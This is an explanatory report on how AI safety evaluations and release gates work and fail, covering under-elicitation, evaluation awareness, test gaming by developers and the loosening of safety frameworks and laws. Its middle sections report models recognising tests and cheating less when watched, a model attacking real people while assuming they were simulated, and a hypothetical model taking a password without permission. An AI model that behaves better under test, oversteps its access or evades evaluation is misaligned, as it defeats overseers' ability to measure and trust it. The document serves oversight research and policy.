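A capability evaluation can prove that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks one. Alder's smaller model broke into three of the 40 practice networks, well below the threshold of ten, but that result depended on the instructions, tools and time that Alder's testers gave the model. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore treats a developer's evaluation as a lower bound on what the model can do. An outsider with better supporting software, more computing power or different hunches about the model's strengths may get more out of it. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), a statement about a model's abilities that omits how testers elicited them is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

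The number of attempts alone can greatly change a test's result. Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of breaking into any of the 40 networks on each attempt. Testers who try each network three times will see it succeed on about six, so it falls below the threshold. A customer who tries each network 50 times with the same model will see it succeed on about 37. Alder's testers did nothing dishonest, but they stopped sooner than an attacker would.

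Users can also improve a model's performance after release. They can give it tools, such as software that searches a network for known flaws. They can fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of the task. Or they can find better instructions, perhaps ones that tell the model to plan its work and check each step. *Frontier Lag* cites Apollo Research's 2024 observation that models that fail without tools or supporting software often succeed when testers provide them.

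AISI's cyberattack tests show how quickly a reassuring result can go out of date. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder simulations. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December both models had solved the hardest simulation in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards switched off. That simulation had stronger security and no planted way in, so the models had to find routes that its designers hadn't meant to leave open. A test built only around planted flaws would not have measured this ability.

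GPT-5.6 Sol did not solve the same simulation in any attempt. This result needs the same caution as a clean safety record, because a model that fails ten times out of ten could still have a true success rate as high as 26 percent. At that rate, an attacker who tried ten more times would have a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

Cyberattack ability is hard to measure, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities models need for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Their organisation, METR, is an independent evaluator that specialises in such measurements.

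An honest developer can take steps against under-elicitation, the failure to draw out an ability the model has. Alder could leave a margin by applying the stronger safeguards at five networks when the law requires them at ten. It could also publish its results as a lower bound on the model's ability and disclose how it got them, as *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* recommends, so others know what its testers didn't try. If Alder sells access to the model, it can watch for customers who find better methods, then test again. It can't do this once it has published the weights, so it should test an open model much harder before release.

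### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, matters most for tests of how a model behaves when nobody is trying to misuse it. If Alder's model recognised the maintenance job as a test, its good behaviour with the password might not predict how it would behave at a real company.

Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. In AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier models mentioned the possibility far less often. The rate was 26.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.7 percent for a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, rising to 36.3 and 17.1 percent when the models reasoned before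 answering. The two studies used different AISI scenarios, so the jump to 96 percent may overstate the change.

Models can also tell tests from real use when researchers ask them to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations. They scored each model by the chance that it rated a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice without prompting.

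Suppose Alder's model said it suspected a test in 96 percent of its 1,000 clean runs. If Alder relied only on the remaining 40, the 3/n rule would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 7.5 percent instead of 0.3 percent. Even that limit may be too low, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

The other 960 runs are still good evidence if the model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test. It is much less clear whether models do this than how often they suspect a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 on a task designed to tempt it into cheating. The model cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the instructions began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent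 of runs without it and 53 percent with it. The work took a couple of days, peralice calls it very tentative, and the comparison used only one task.

A change of that size could make a test much less likely to catch a model that cheats. Suppose a regulator runs a task five times and fails any model that cheats even once. A model that cheats 34 percent of the time would fail in 87 percent of cases. If recognising the test cut its cheating to 7 percent, it would fail in only 30 percent, the same catch rate as the weaker test in the table. Running the task 40 times would raise the catch rate to about 95 percent. But more runs wouldn't help if the model always recognised the test and never cheated when it did.

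Tests can also make models look less safe than they are. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did, and true and false explanations moved the results in opposite directions. The line that peralice added also hinted at what the test measured, which may be why it had such a large effect on Fable 5.2. A regulator using tests like OpenAI's might therefore block safe models as well as pass dangerous ones.

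It would be risky, though, to excuse bad behaviour because the model thought nothing was real. During an AISI cyber evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had no part in the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model believes it is in a simulation.

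*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested was linked to a concrete choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how much the model's behaviour changed, or whether it changed for better or worse. Without that information, a regulator can't work out how far to discount the test result. Bharadwaj summarises work by AISI and the research company Goodfire, which found that voiced awareness of being tested made newer open-weight models look safer than they were.

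More realistic tests should help, at least for ordinary work. Souly and colleagues ran everyday coding tasks in a close imitation of a real coding assistant. Even the best model could tell the imitation from real use only 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Their scenarios for sabotaging safety research were easier to recognise, partly because few models are given such high-stakes work in real use. They found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested, but warned that they might have missed a model that sabotages research only when it is confident it won't be caught.

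*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model's outputs expressed suspicion of being tested so often that the tests were unreliable. A law that requires a pass must specify whether such a model can be released. Allowing release would exempt any model that evaluators can't assess, but forbidding it might force a developer to wait until someone invents a better test.

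### Crash tests and drug trials

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, doubt that better tests would be enough. They argue that regulators treat AI safety tests like crash tests without having the physics that makes crash tests informative. Engineers know what determines the result of a crash, such as the car's speed and construction. They can therefore infer that a car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h should also withstand one at any lower speed, and that a head-on crash reveals little about a side impact, which they can test separately. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI models, so nobody knows which differences between the test and real use will matter.

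A safety test result may not hold when the same requests are formatted differently. Stanovsky and colleagues wrote 160 dangerous requests in 20 formats each, changing only details such as punctuation and capital letters. They gave the requests to 11 models and counted refusals as safe. For most of the models, the safety score varied by at least 5 percentage points between the best format and the worst, and for one it varied by 20. If the pass mark fell between a model's best and worst scores, the model could pass or fail depending on which format the testers used.

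The models were fairly small and had no separate monitoring program like Alder's. Comparing the best of 20 scores with the worst also makes the variation look large. But chance doesn't explain all of the variation, since about a quarter of the pairwise comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. Changing the punctuation is also a far smaller change than moving from a simulated company to a real one.

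Stanovsky and colleagues conclude that regulators should stop relying on benchmarks. For high-risk uses, such as medical diagnosis, they would require human oversight and audits of what the system does in practice. That could work for a hospital, but it would do little about a criminal using Alder's model, who would not let anyone review the results.

One reply is that doctors manage with only partial theory. They have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without fully understanding how it works. They rely on trials that give a drug to people like its eventual patients and compare them with similar people who don't take it. Alder could borrow from this method by drawing its test jobs at random from the work customers give its models. The 3/n limit would then apply to real use, and the sample would include customers' odd formats and vague instructions in roughly their usual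 proportions.

The reply is good for ordinary use, though drug trials have the same sampling limit. If 1,500 patients take a drug and none has a particular bad reaction, as many as one patient in 500 might still have it. Regulators therefore keep monitoring drugs after approving them, and AI companies can do the same with their models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, because each method has gaps.

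Models differ from drugs in three ways that weaken the comparison with medicine. A drug's chemistry stays the same after approval, but users can give a model new tools the next day. Drug researchers can give some patients a dummy pill to correct for the fact that patients may feel better just because they are in a trial, but AI testers have no equally dependable way to correct for a model that recognises a test. Attackers will also keep searching for the one request that gets past Alder's safeguards, while nobody searches for the one patient a drug will harm. Alder would learn almost nothing about that request from a random sample of customers' jobs, so it still needs skilled people to look for it before launch and for as long as the model is on sale.

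## How a developer can pass without making the model safer

Twice since the 1990s, regulators have caught companies selling diesel engines in the United States that met pollution limits in the official test but exceeded them on the road. These companies were gaming a condition of release, since a vehicle can't go on sale there without a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that it meets the limits. Coglianese and Nash's *The Law of the Test* (2017) reconstructs the first case and argues that it should have prepared the EPA for the second.

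### Two diesel scandals

In the 1990s, the EPA's laboratory test for truck engines took 20 minutes and imitated city driving. Manufacturers programmed the engines' onboard computers to switch to different settings on the highway. By the EPA's estimate, this cut fuel use by 4 to 8 percent, but it raised emissions of nitrogen oxides, which help form smog and soot, to as much as three times the limit. According to the Department of Justice's *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement With Diesel Engine Industry* (1998), seven companies with 95 percent of the American market made 1.3 million of these engines. Coglianese and Nash, in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, write that the extra pollution may have contributed to more than 4,100 early deaths.

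The EPA discovered the problem in 1997, when it tested one company's engine. The seven companies settled in October 1998 and agreed to spend more than $1 billion, mostly on cleaner engines, repairs and further testing. The civil penalty was $83.4 million, or about $64 per engine.

The companies denied breaking the law. *Regulating by Litigation* (Morriss, Yandle and Dorchak, 2004), an article partly funded by Caterpillar, one of the seven, sets out their defence. The companies argued that the numerical limits applied only to the driving conditions in the test, and that the EPA had known about the practice for years. In 1991, Mercedes-Benz had shown officials that the timing of a competitor's engine changed once it had run for longer than the test.

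Because the companies settled, no court decided whether the law required clean engines or only engines that passed the test. An AI law could answer the equivalent question in advance by treating a pass as evidence of safety rather than the developer's whole obligation, and by forbidding developers from making a model behave better in tests than in use.

Regulators responded with more demanding tests. The settlement added further tests to the standard 20-minute one, and EPA's *Control of Emissions of Air Pollution From New Motor Vehicles* (2005) required manufacturers to measure truck exhaust on the road with portable equipment, starting with model year 2007. But the programme covered only heavy-duty engines, so passenger cars could still pass if their emissions were low only in the laboratory.

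According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles, starting with model year 2009, with software that detected an official emissions test and turned the full pollution controls on only during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides.

Outsiders found the discrepancy when the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit group, paid researchers at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars around California with portable testing equipment. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, reported that one car exceeded the limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20, though both had met it in a California laboratory. The third car mostly complied on the road, which suggested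 that a diesel car could be clean outside the laboratory. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two high emitters as Volkswagens.

The EPA and California followed up, and Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that it had used the software, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. In January 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion in civil penalties. The penalties came to about $7,300 per vehicle, more than 100 times what the truck-engine makers had paid per engine. The EPA also began screening for such software in its routine checks.

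Alder could build something similar with a few lines of code that recognise the regulator's account and turn on stricter monitoring for it alone. An inspector who signed up as an ordinary customer might expose this quickly. A model that recognises tests by itself would be harder to deal with, because it could do so without anyone at Alder having planned it.

Companies can also cheat under a process duty. In *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, published in The Regulatory Review, Coglianese accepts that fraud and gaming can arise under any type of rule, but thinks rules about results may make them more likely, because a company that is free to choose its method can choose one that satisfies only the test.

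### Five quieter ways to pass

Most ways of gaming an AI test need no hidden software. Which ones are useful depends on whether the developer wants a high score, as Alder does on its safeguard test, or a low one, as it does on its capability evaluation.

#### Training on the test

To raise its safeguard score, Alder could train the model on the 500 attacks in the test. The score would be accurate for those attacks but would misrepresent how well the safeguards stop others. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured the effect of this kind of training on a small model. A version trained on 15,000 ordinary examples averaged 42.5 percent on six mathematics and science benchmarks. Another version, trained on about 14,000 examples that included all six benchmarks in full three times, averaged 53.3 percent.

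That experiment concerns capability tests, on which developers usually want high scores. On a test for dangerous abilities, the same training would make a model look more dangerous, so a developer hoping to avoid having its release blocked would have no reason to use it.

There is less evidence about safeguards. Young (2025) tested ten safety filters in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. The filter with the highest overall accuracy scored 91 percent on public prompts and 33.8 percent on new ones. Training on the public prompts could explain the gap, but so could the fact that the new prompts were of a different kind. Outsiders often can't check what a model was trained on. Most developers don't track or disclose whether test questions were in the training data, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

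New questions are probably the best way to expose this kind of training. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested whether three frontier models could guess hidden answer options in multiple-choice questions. The models succeeded much less often on newly generated questions than on older benchmarks, which suggests that they had already seen some of the older questions. A search that finds no test questions in the training data is weaker evidence because, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out, the result depends on the method and on what the investigators could see.

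#### Fixing only what the test caught

Most of the 15 attacks that initially got past Alder's safeguards exploited one weakness in the monitoring program, which Alder's staff fixed. They could instead have written 15 narrow rules that blocked only those attacks. The safeguards would then have stopped all 500 attacks, but they would have been almost no better against real criminals.

Alder could do this without falsifying any results, but passing would falsely suggest that it had repaired the weakness behind the failures. A regulator could find out by rewording the old attacks or changing their targets. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, propose a similar check for benchmarks in general, in which testers choose the alterations before scoring the model, then publish its scores on both the original and altered questions. A difference too large to be chance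 is evidence, though not proof, that the model has learned the pattern of the test.

Designing a product to pass a narrow test can do harm even if nobody means to cheat. The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* describes how early American air bags met a test that used dummies the size of an average man. The bags protected many people but killed children and smaller adults in otherwise minor accidents. Regulators later required tests with dummies of several sizes.

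#### Testing too gently

The simplest way to get a low score on a capability evaluation is to make few attempts at each task. If Alder leaves the number of attempts out of its report, readers may mistake a weak test for a thorough one. An outsider could expose this by repeating the test with more attempts and better tools, but Alder may not have reported how much effort it made, which the outsider would need to exceed.

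Angulo and colleagues looked for this information in 41 documents, of which 21 were released by seven organisations and 20 were research papers on evaluation. Only 13 percent stated the elicitation budget, the effort put into drawing out the model's abilities. That figure is rough because the two people who classified the documents often disagreed about when a category applied, but the share was below 25 percent in every group of documents.

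#### Testing one version and selling another

Meta launched its Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025. Its announcement, quoted by Willison (2025), advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena (also called Chatbot Arena), a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The score belonged to an "experimental chat version", which was not the version Meta released.

LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. In these, the experimental version gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, as The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported. LMArena ranked the released version well behind the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to *Meta's Maverick AI Falls Short in LM Arena Benchmark Rankings*.

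In Meta's partial defence, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that the leaderboard's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. LMArena changed its policies and said, in a statement reproduced by Willison, that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said the results "were fudged a little bit". The team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

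This contest measured which chatbot people preferred, and no safety rule depended on it. But a developer could pass a safety gate in the same way. Suppose Alder passes with the monitoring program that reads a customer's conversations together. A month after launch, Alder replaces it with a cheaper program that reads them separately. The test result is still genuine, but it no longer applies to the product that customers and criminals are using.

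#### Reporting the best result

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied two million comparisons on Chatbot Arena, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta had 27 private versions on the leaderboard shortly before it launched Llama 4, and Google had ten in the first three months of 2025. The paper found no private versions from academic laboratories in that period.

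Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model to see how much luck could affect the score. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The difference was within the margin of error, so a company that published only the better score would gain a few places by chance. If these are the usual 95 percent margins, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

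Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The study concerns capability rankings, so it can't show how often developers select their safety results. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) says that developers have reasons to disclose safety information selectively, but that is an argument from incentives. A company might also be more careful when a false report could break the law. But choosing the best result gives the same statistical advantage on any test with an element of chance.

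### Trying again until the model passes

Suppose Alder's safeguards really stop about 98.4 percent of attacks, while the law requires 99 percent. The safeguards have roughly a 20 percent chance of passing any one round of 500 attacks. The chance that they fail five independent rounds in a row is 0.8^5, or 33 percent, so they have a 67 percent chance of passing at least one, even if Alder changes nothing between rounds. With ten rounds, the chance rises to 89 percent.

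A regulator can prevent this by counting every round. Suppose a safer model's safeguards stop about 99.4 percent of attacks, which gives it roughly a 90 percent chance of passing any one round. The table compares four rules.

| Rule | Chance that the 98.4% safeguards pass | Chance that the 99.4% safeguards pass |
|---|---|---|
| One round only | 20% | 90% |
| Best of five rounds | 67% | Almost 100% |
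| Pass at least three of five rounds | 6% | 99% |
| Combine all five rounds into one test | About 1% | 99% |

Combining the rounds works best because it gives the regulator a sample of 2,500 attacks. The weaker safeguards would let about 40 of these through, well above the 25 that the law allows. Combining the rounds also treats the safer developer better than a single round does. This accuracy requires five times as many test attacks, which burdens both parties.

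Counting every round works only if the regulator knows about all of them. If Alder could run ten rounds in secret and submit the best five, the weaker safeguards would have a 32 percent chance of passing the three-in-five rule.

A gate should, however, encourage retests after a real repair, such as Alder's change to the monitoring program. If the law had banned retests, Alder would have had less reason to make the repair. The regulator therefore needs to know what changed between rounds. It can start a new count of failures after a substantial change, but it should keep the earlier failures in the total if the change was trivial.

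Vehicle inspections suggest another way to detect manipulation. *Discretion and manipulation by experts* (2012) found a sharp break in the distribution of emissions results at the pass mark. When the state tightened its limits, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately, an improvement that legitimate repairs could not explain. An AI regulator could likewise look for too many results just above 99 percent. With only a handful of developers, it might wait years for a clear pattern, but it could see one sooner if developers had to submit the results of every test round.

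### What the countermeasures cost

#### Secret and rotating tests

A secret test prevents a developer from training on the exact questions, but Angulo and colleagues identify four other ways that information about the answers can inflate a score. A model can learn from the documents behind a question, from later news about the event it concerns or from many similar questions. It can also find the answer during the test, for example by searching the web. Secrecy also doesn't prevent Alder from testing too gently or changing the product after it passes.

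A test may not stay secret for long. If Alder runs the model on its own computers, it receives every prompt the regulator sends. Singh and colleagues point out that companies serving their own models on Chatbot Arena could collect all the prompts sent to those models. They also found that when Arena data made up 70 percent of a model's training examples, the model won 49.9 percent of comparisons on a closely related test, up from 23.5 percent with no Arena data. The model improved little on other tasks.

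The regulator should therefore treat a question as public after using it on a developer's system. It could instead run the model on its own computers, but would then have to protect a copy of the weights from theft.

Secrecy also makes it harder to challenge a mistake. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a checklist for reporting AI evaluations, includes an explanation of how testers balanced preventing contamination with letting other people reproduce the result. If Alder fails by two attacks, it will want to know whether the testers wrongly counted two harmless answers as dangerous. An independent referee could check the answers without revealing the whole test, though Alder would have to delay its launch.

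Rotating tests need constant maintenance, and one year's questions may be harder than the next year's. The regulator can include some of the same questions in both years' tests to compare their difficulty, but repeated questions are easier to leak. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) chose each question according to how much it would reveal about the model being tested. This cut the number of questions about a hundredfold on some of the six safety benchmarks studied. The method could make frequent checks cheaper, but it probably wouldn't replace the large samples needed to show that fewer than 1 percent of attacks succeed.

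#### A record of what passed

Recording the exact weights takes very little work. Alder can run the file through a standard function that produces a short code, and changing even one weight will almost certainly change the code. An inspector with access to Alder's computers can later check whether the model in use is the one that passed.

This would expose a substitution like Meta's, but it would miss Alder's cheaper monitoring program, because the weights would be the same. The record also has to cover the monitoring program, the model's standing instructions and the tools it can use. Companies change these often, sometimes to fix a newly discovered weakness. If every change required a full retest, customers might remain exposed while Alder waited for permission to install a repair. The law could let Alder install urgent repairs immediately and test them afterwards, but require a test before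 any change that weakens a safeguard.

#### Registering the test in advance

Before testing starts, Alder could file a plan that names the version, the number of attempts, the pass mark and the grounds for discarding a failed run. Afterwards it would have to report every result. It could no longer discard four bad rounds, or decide after seeing the scores that an inconvenient test didn't count. Singh and colleagues propose similar rules for Chatbot Arena. They would ban withdrawing scores and set a public limit on how many private versions a company can test at once, perhaps three.

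Deciding what counts as an attempt is difficult. Alder should test its model constantly during development, and reporting every experiment would overwhelm the regulator and might discourage Alder from experimenting. A better rule would count only official rounds and use new attacks in each one. Alder could still rehearse in private, but a lucky result there would not carry over to the official round.

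A fixed plan can also stop testers from investigating unexpected results. In Alder's case, they might notice halfway through that the safeguards fail when a request switches languages. The rules should let them investigate, but should also require them to report the extra tests separately. Registering a weak plan won't make it thorough, so someone has to review the proposed effort before testing begins.

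#### Testing after release

Testing the product on sale can expose all five forms of gaming, provided the testers use new attacks and try hard enough. The American truck programme is again a useful example, because it requires manufacturers to test engines already in service. Under the rule reproduced by J. J. Keller, the EPA may void a manufacturer's certificate if the manufacturer doesn't meet its testing obligations. An AI regulator would also need testers who buy access through ordinary accounts, so that Alder can't prepare a special version for them.

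These testers would look like criminals, so Alder's monitoring program will ban them if it works. That is a good result for Alder, but it ends the test. The regulator would need many accounts and legal protection for the people using them. Testing after release also can't prevent harm that occurs before the testers find a problem. Volkswagen, for example, deceived regulators for nearly seven years. If a company publishes a model's weights, a later failure may lead to a fine, but nobody can recall every copy.

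For models that stay on the developer's computers, even a small testing programme could be worthwhile. According to Thiruvengadam (2019), a member of the West Virginia team, an award of about $69,000 funded the road tests that exposed Volkswagen. Volkswagen later paid $4.3 billion in penalties. Thiruvengadam also says luck played a major role, so an AI law should fund such tests every year instead of relying on outsiders to think of them.

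## How thresholds are moved and gates weakened

An AI company that can't pass a safety test may be able to change the rule that sets the consequences of failing, because AI companies write their own safety frameworks and many of them lobby the legislators who write the laws. Volkswagen couldn't rewrite American pollution limits, so it deceived regulators.

Before the repairs, Alder's model broke into 22 of the 40 practice networks, and its safeguards stopped 97 percent of attacks. Each change in the table would let Alder launch that version without improving it or misreporting any result.

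| Change to the rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Redefine the threshold | Stronger safeguards at 10 networks | Stronger safeguards at 25 networks |
| Lower the safeguard | Stop 99 percent of attacks | Stop 95 percent |
| Replace a halt with a report | No launch below 99 percent | Launch, and publish the reasons |
| Make an exception for rivals | 99 percent in all cases | 99 percent, unless a rival has launched with less |
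| Add a deadline | No launch until the regulator finishes testing | Launch after 30 days, finished or not |
| Raise the legal standard | The regulator can block a model that fails | The regulator must convince a court that disaster is imminent |

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the passage. The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and required higher levels for more dangerous models.

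Anthropic loosened its testing rules in October 2024, extending the interval between rounds of tests from three months to six. It disclosed that it had finished its latest round under the original policy three days late. Anthropic said the short interval had pushed staff to test often rather than well. That explanation is easier to believe because the company also admitted that some of its tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step.

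The next important change narrowed the ASL-3 Security Standard, which is meant to stop thieves from taking a model's weights. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) excludes "both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders". An insider counts as sophisticated if they have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or can request temporary access. The standard therefore no longer had to stop an employee who worked with those systems every day, even if no foreign state was involved.

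Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under ASL-3. Anthropic argued that the weapons danger at this level came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, so the standard didn't need to cover these insiders. That argument does address the danger, but an insider who stole the weights could publish them, and then anyone could use the model without safeguards. The timing also weakens Anthropic's case, because it narrowed the standard just before it had to meet it.

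Version 2.2 still included a narrow duty to halt. Anthropic would pause training if a new model was at least as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security and that security wasn't ready. Weak protections against misuse would not stop training. If Anthropic couldn't make a released model safe enough even with temporary measures, it would withdraw the model. If it couldn't secure the weights, it would delete them. It expected to do either only rarely.

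Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed the duty to pause. Firstpost reported that the company confirmed it would "no longer abide by its commitment to pause" and blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The new policy instead has a roadmap of safety goals and regular Risk Reports. Anthropic (2026) said the rewrite included measures to "increase the transparency and accountability of our decision-making"; the measures may do that, but publishing a report can't by itself delay a launch.

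GovAI points out that Anthropic gave up promises about future models but did not lower any protections already in place. Version 2.2 had required at least enough security to stop thieves working for a state for any model that could dramatically speed up AI research. Version 3.0 turned a comparable standard, Security Level 4 on a scale from the research institute RAND, into a recommendation for the whole industry.

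The research thresholds changed too. The lower of the two in version 2.2 was the ability to do the whole job of a junior, remote Anthropic researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, the rewritten policy replaced that threshold. The current research threshold is a model that could replace the company's entire research staff or double the speed of AI progress, which is close to the higher threshold in version 2.2. The sabotage threshold covers some of the danger that the lower one was meant to catch, and Anthropic had already started writing reports on the sabotage risk of its strongest models. Even so, Anthropic dropped the lower threshold when it was finding it hard to rule out that its models had reached it.

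In 2025 Anthropic listed cyberattack as an ability that needed investigation and said it aimed to settle a threshold for it in a later version of its policy. The version now in force, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still has no such threshold, although hacking has since become the most visible danger from models.

Some of the later changes made the policy stricter. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of the company's Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Another change that month clarified that the company remains free to pause development whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, though it no longer promises to pause, as it did in 2023.

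### Exceptions for rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its Preparedness Framework. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". Before making a change, OpenAI would have to confirm what the rival had done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would then have to announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

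Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had a similar exception in a footnote. If a rival passed a capability threshold without equivalent protections, or was about to, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". If it did, it would also acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic's exception was looser than OpenAI's, because it could apply before the rival had crossed the threshold and didn't require Anthropic to stay safer than the rival. Version 3.0 moved its discussion of competitors to a separate appendix.

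Anthropic's justification was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". This could be true of every company that used the exception even if together they increased the risk substantially. Suppose five companies each face 500 attempted attacks. Birch stops 90 percent and lets 50 through. The other four stop 99 percent and let five through each, so the total is 70. Now each of the four lowers its safeguards to 95 percent, which is still well above Birch's level. Each lets through 20 more attacks than before, far fewer than Birch's 50, but the total rises from 70 to 150.

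The exception makes more sense if criminals can easily switch to Birch, because Alder's stricter safeguards would then mostly inconvenience its other customers. But this reasoning applies only to misuse. If Alder's model takes an administrator's password without permission while doing maintenance for a hospital, the hospital is harmed just as much even if Birch's model does the same to someone else. A rival's carelessness is therefore a poor reason to relax protections against a model's own misbehaviour.

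### Launching first and reporting later

A company can also weaken a gate without changing its framework, by releasing a model before it publishes the safety evidence. In July 2023 OpenAI, Google and other companies promised the White House they would publish reports on all new significant public releases. OpenAI launched its Deep Research tool on 2 February 2025 and published the system card about three weeks later. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and also took about three weeks to publish a model card. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

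Google had labelled its release "experimental". Much like a higher threshold, such a label exempts a model from the rule without loosening the rule's requirements. It also makes the report less useful by delaying it. If Alder's system card appears three weeks after launch, a hospital may have given the model access to its network before reading about the 97 percent.

SB 53 has since made this kind of delay riskier in California, because a developer must publish its report by the time it launches a new frontier model. But companies can still dispute what counts as new, as Google did over Deep Think.

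### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law was much stricter. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have barred developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. Critical harm included mass casualties from a biological weapon and $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill set no pass mark, so whether Alder could launch at 97 percent would have depended on what a court considered unreasonable. It was still a gate, because a developer could have broken the law simply by releasing a model that was too dangerous.

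Legislators had weakened the bill before they passed it. In July 2024 Anthropic proposed amendments based on "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement", as quoted in *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Under this approach, the state would hold companies responsible for catastrophes they caused rather than decide how they should prevent them. In August legislators limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred and dropped a planned state agency for frontier models, but they kept the ban on unreasonably dangerous releases.

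Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their uses were. The law he signed a year later, SB 53, left out three of the earlier bill's main requirements:

- the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm
- the duty to be able to shut a model down completely
- the annual audit by an outside firm.

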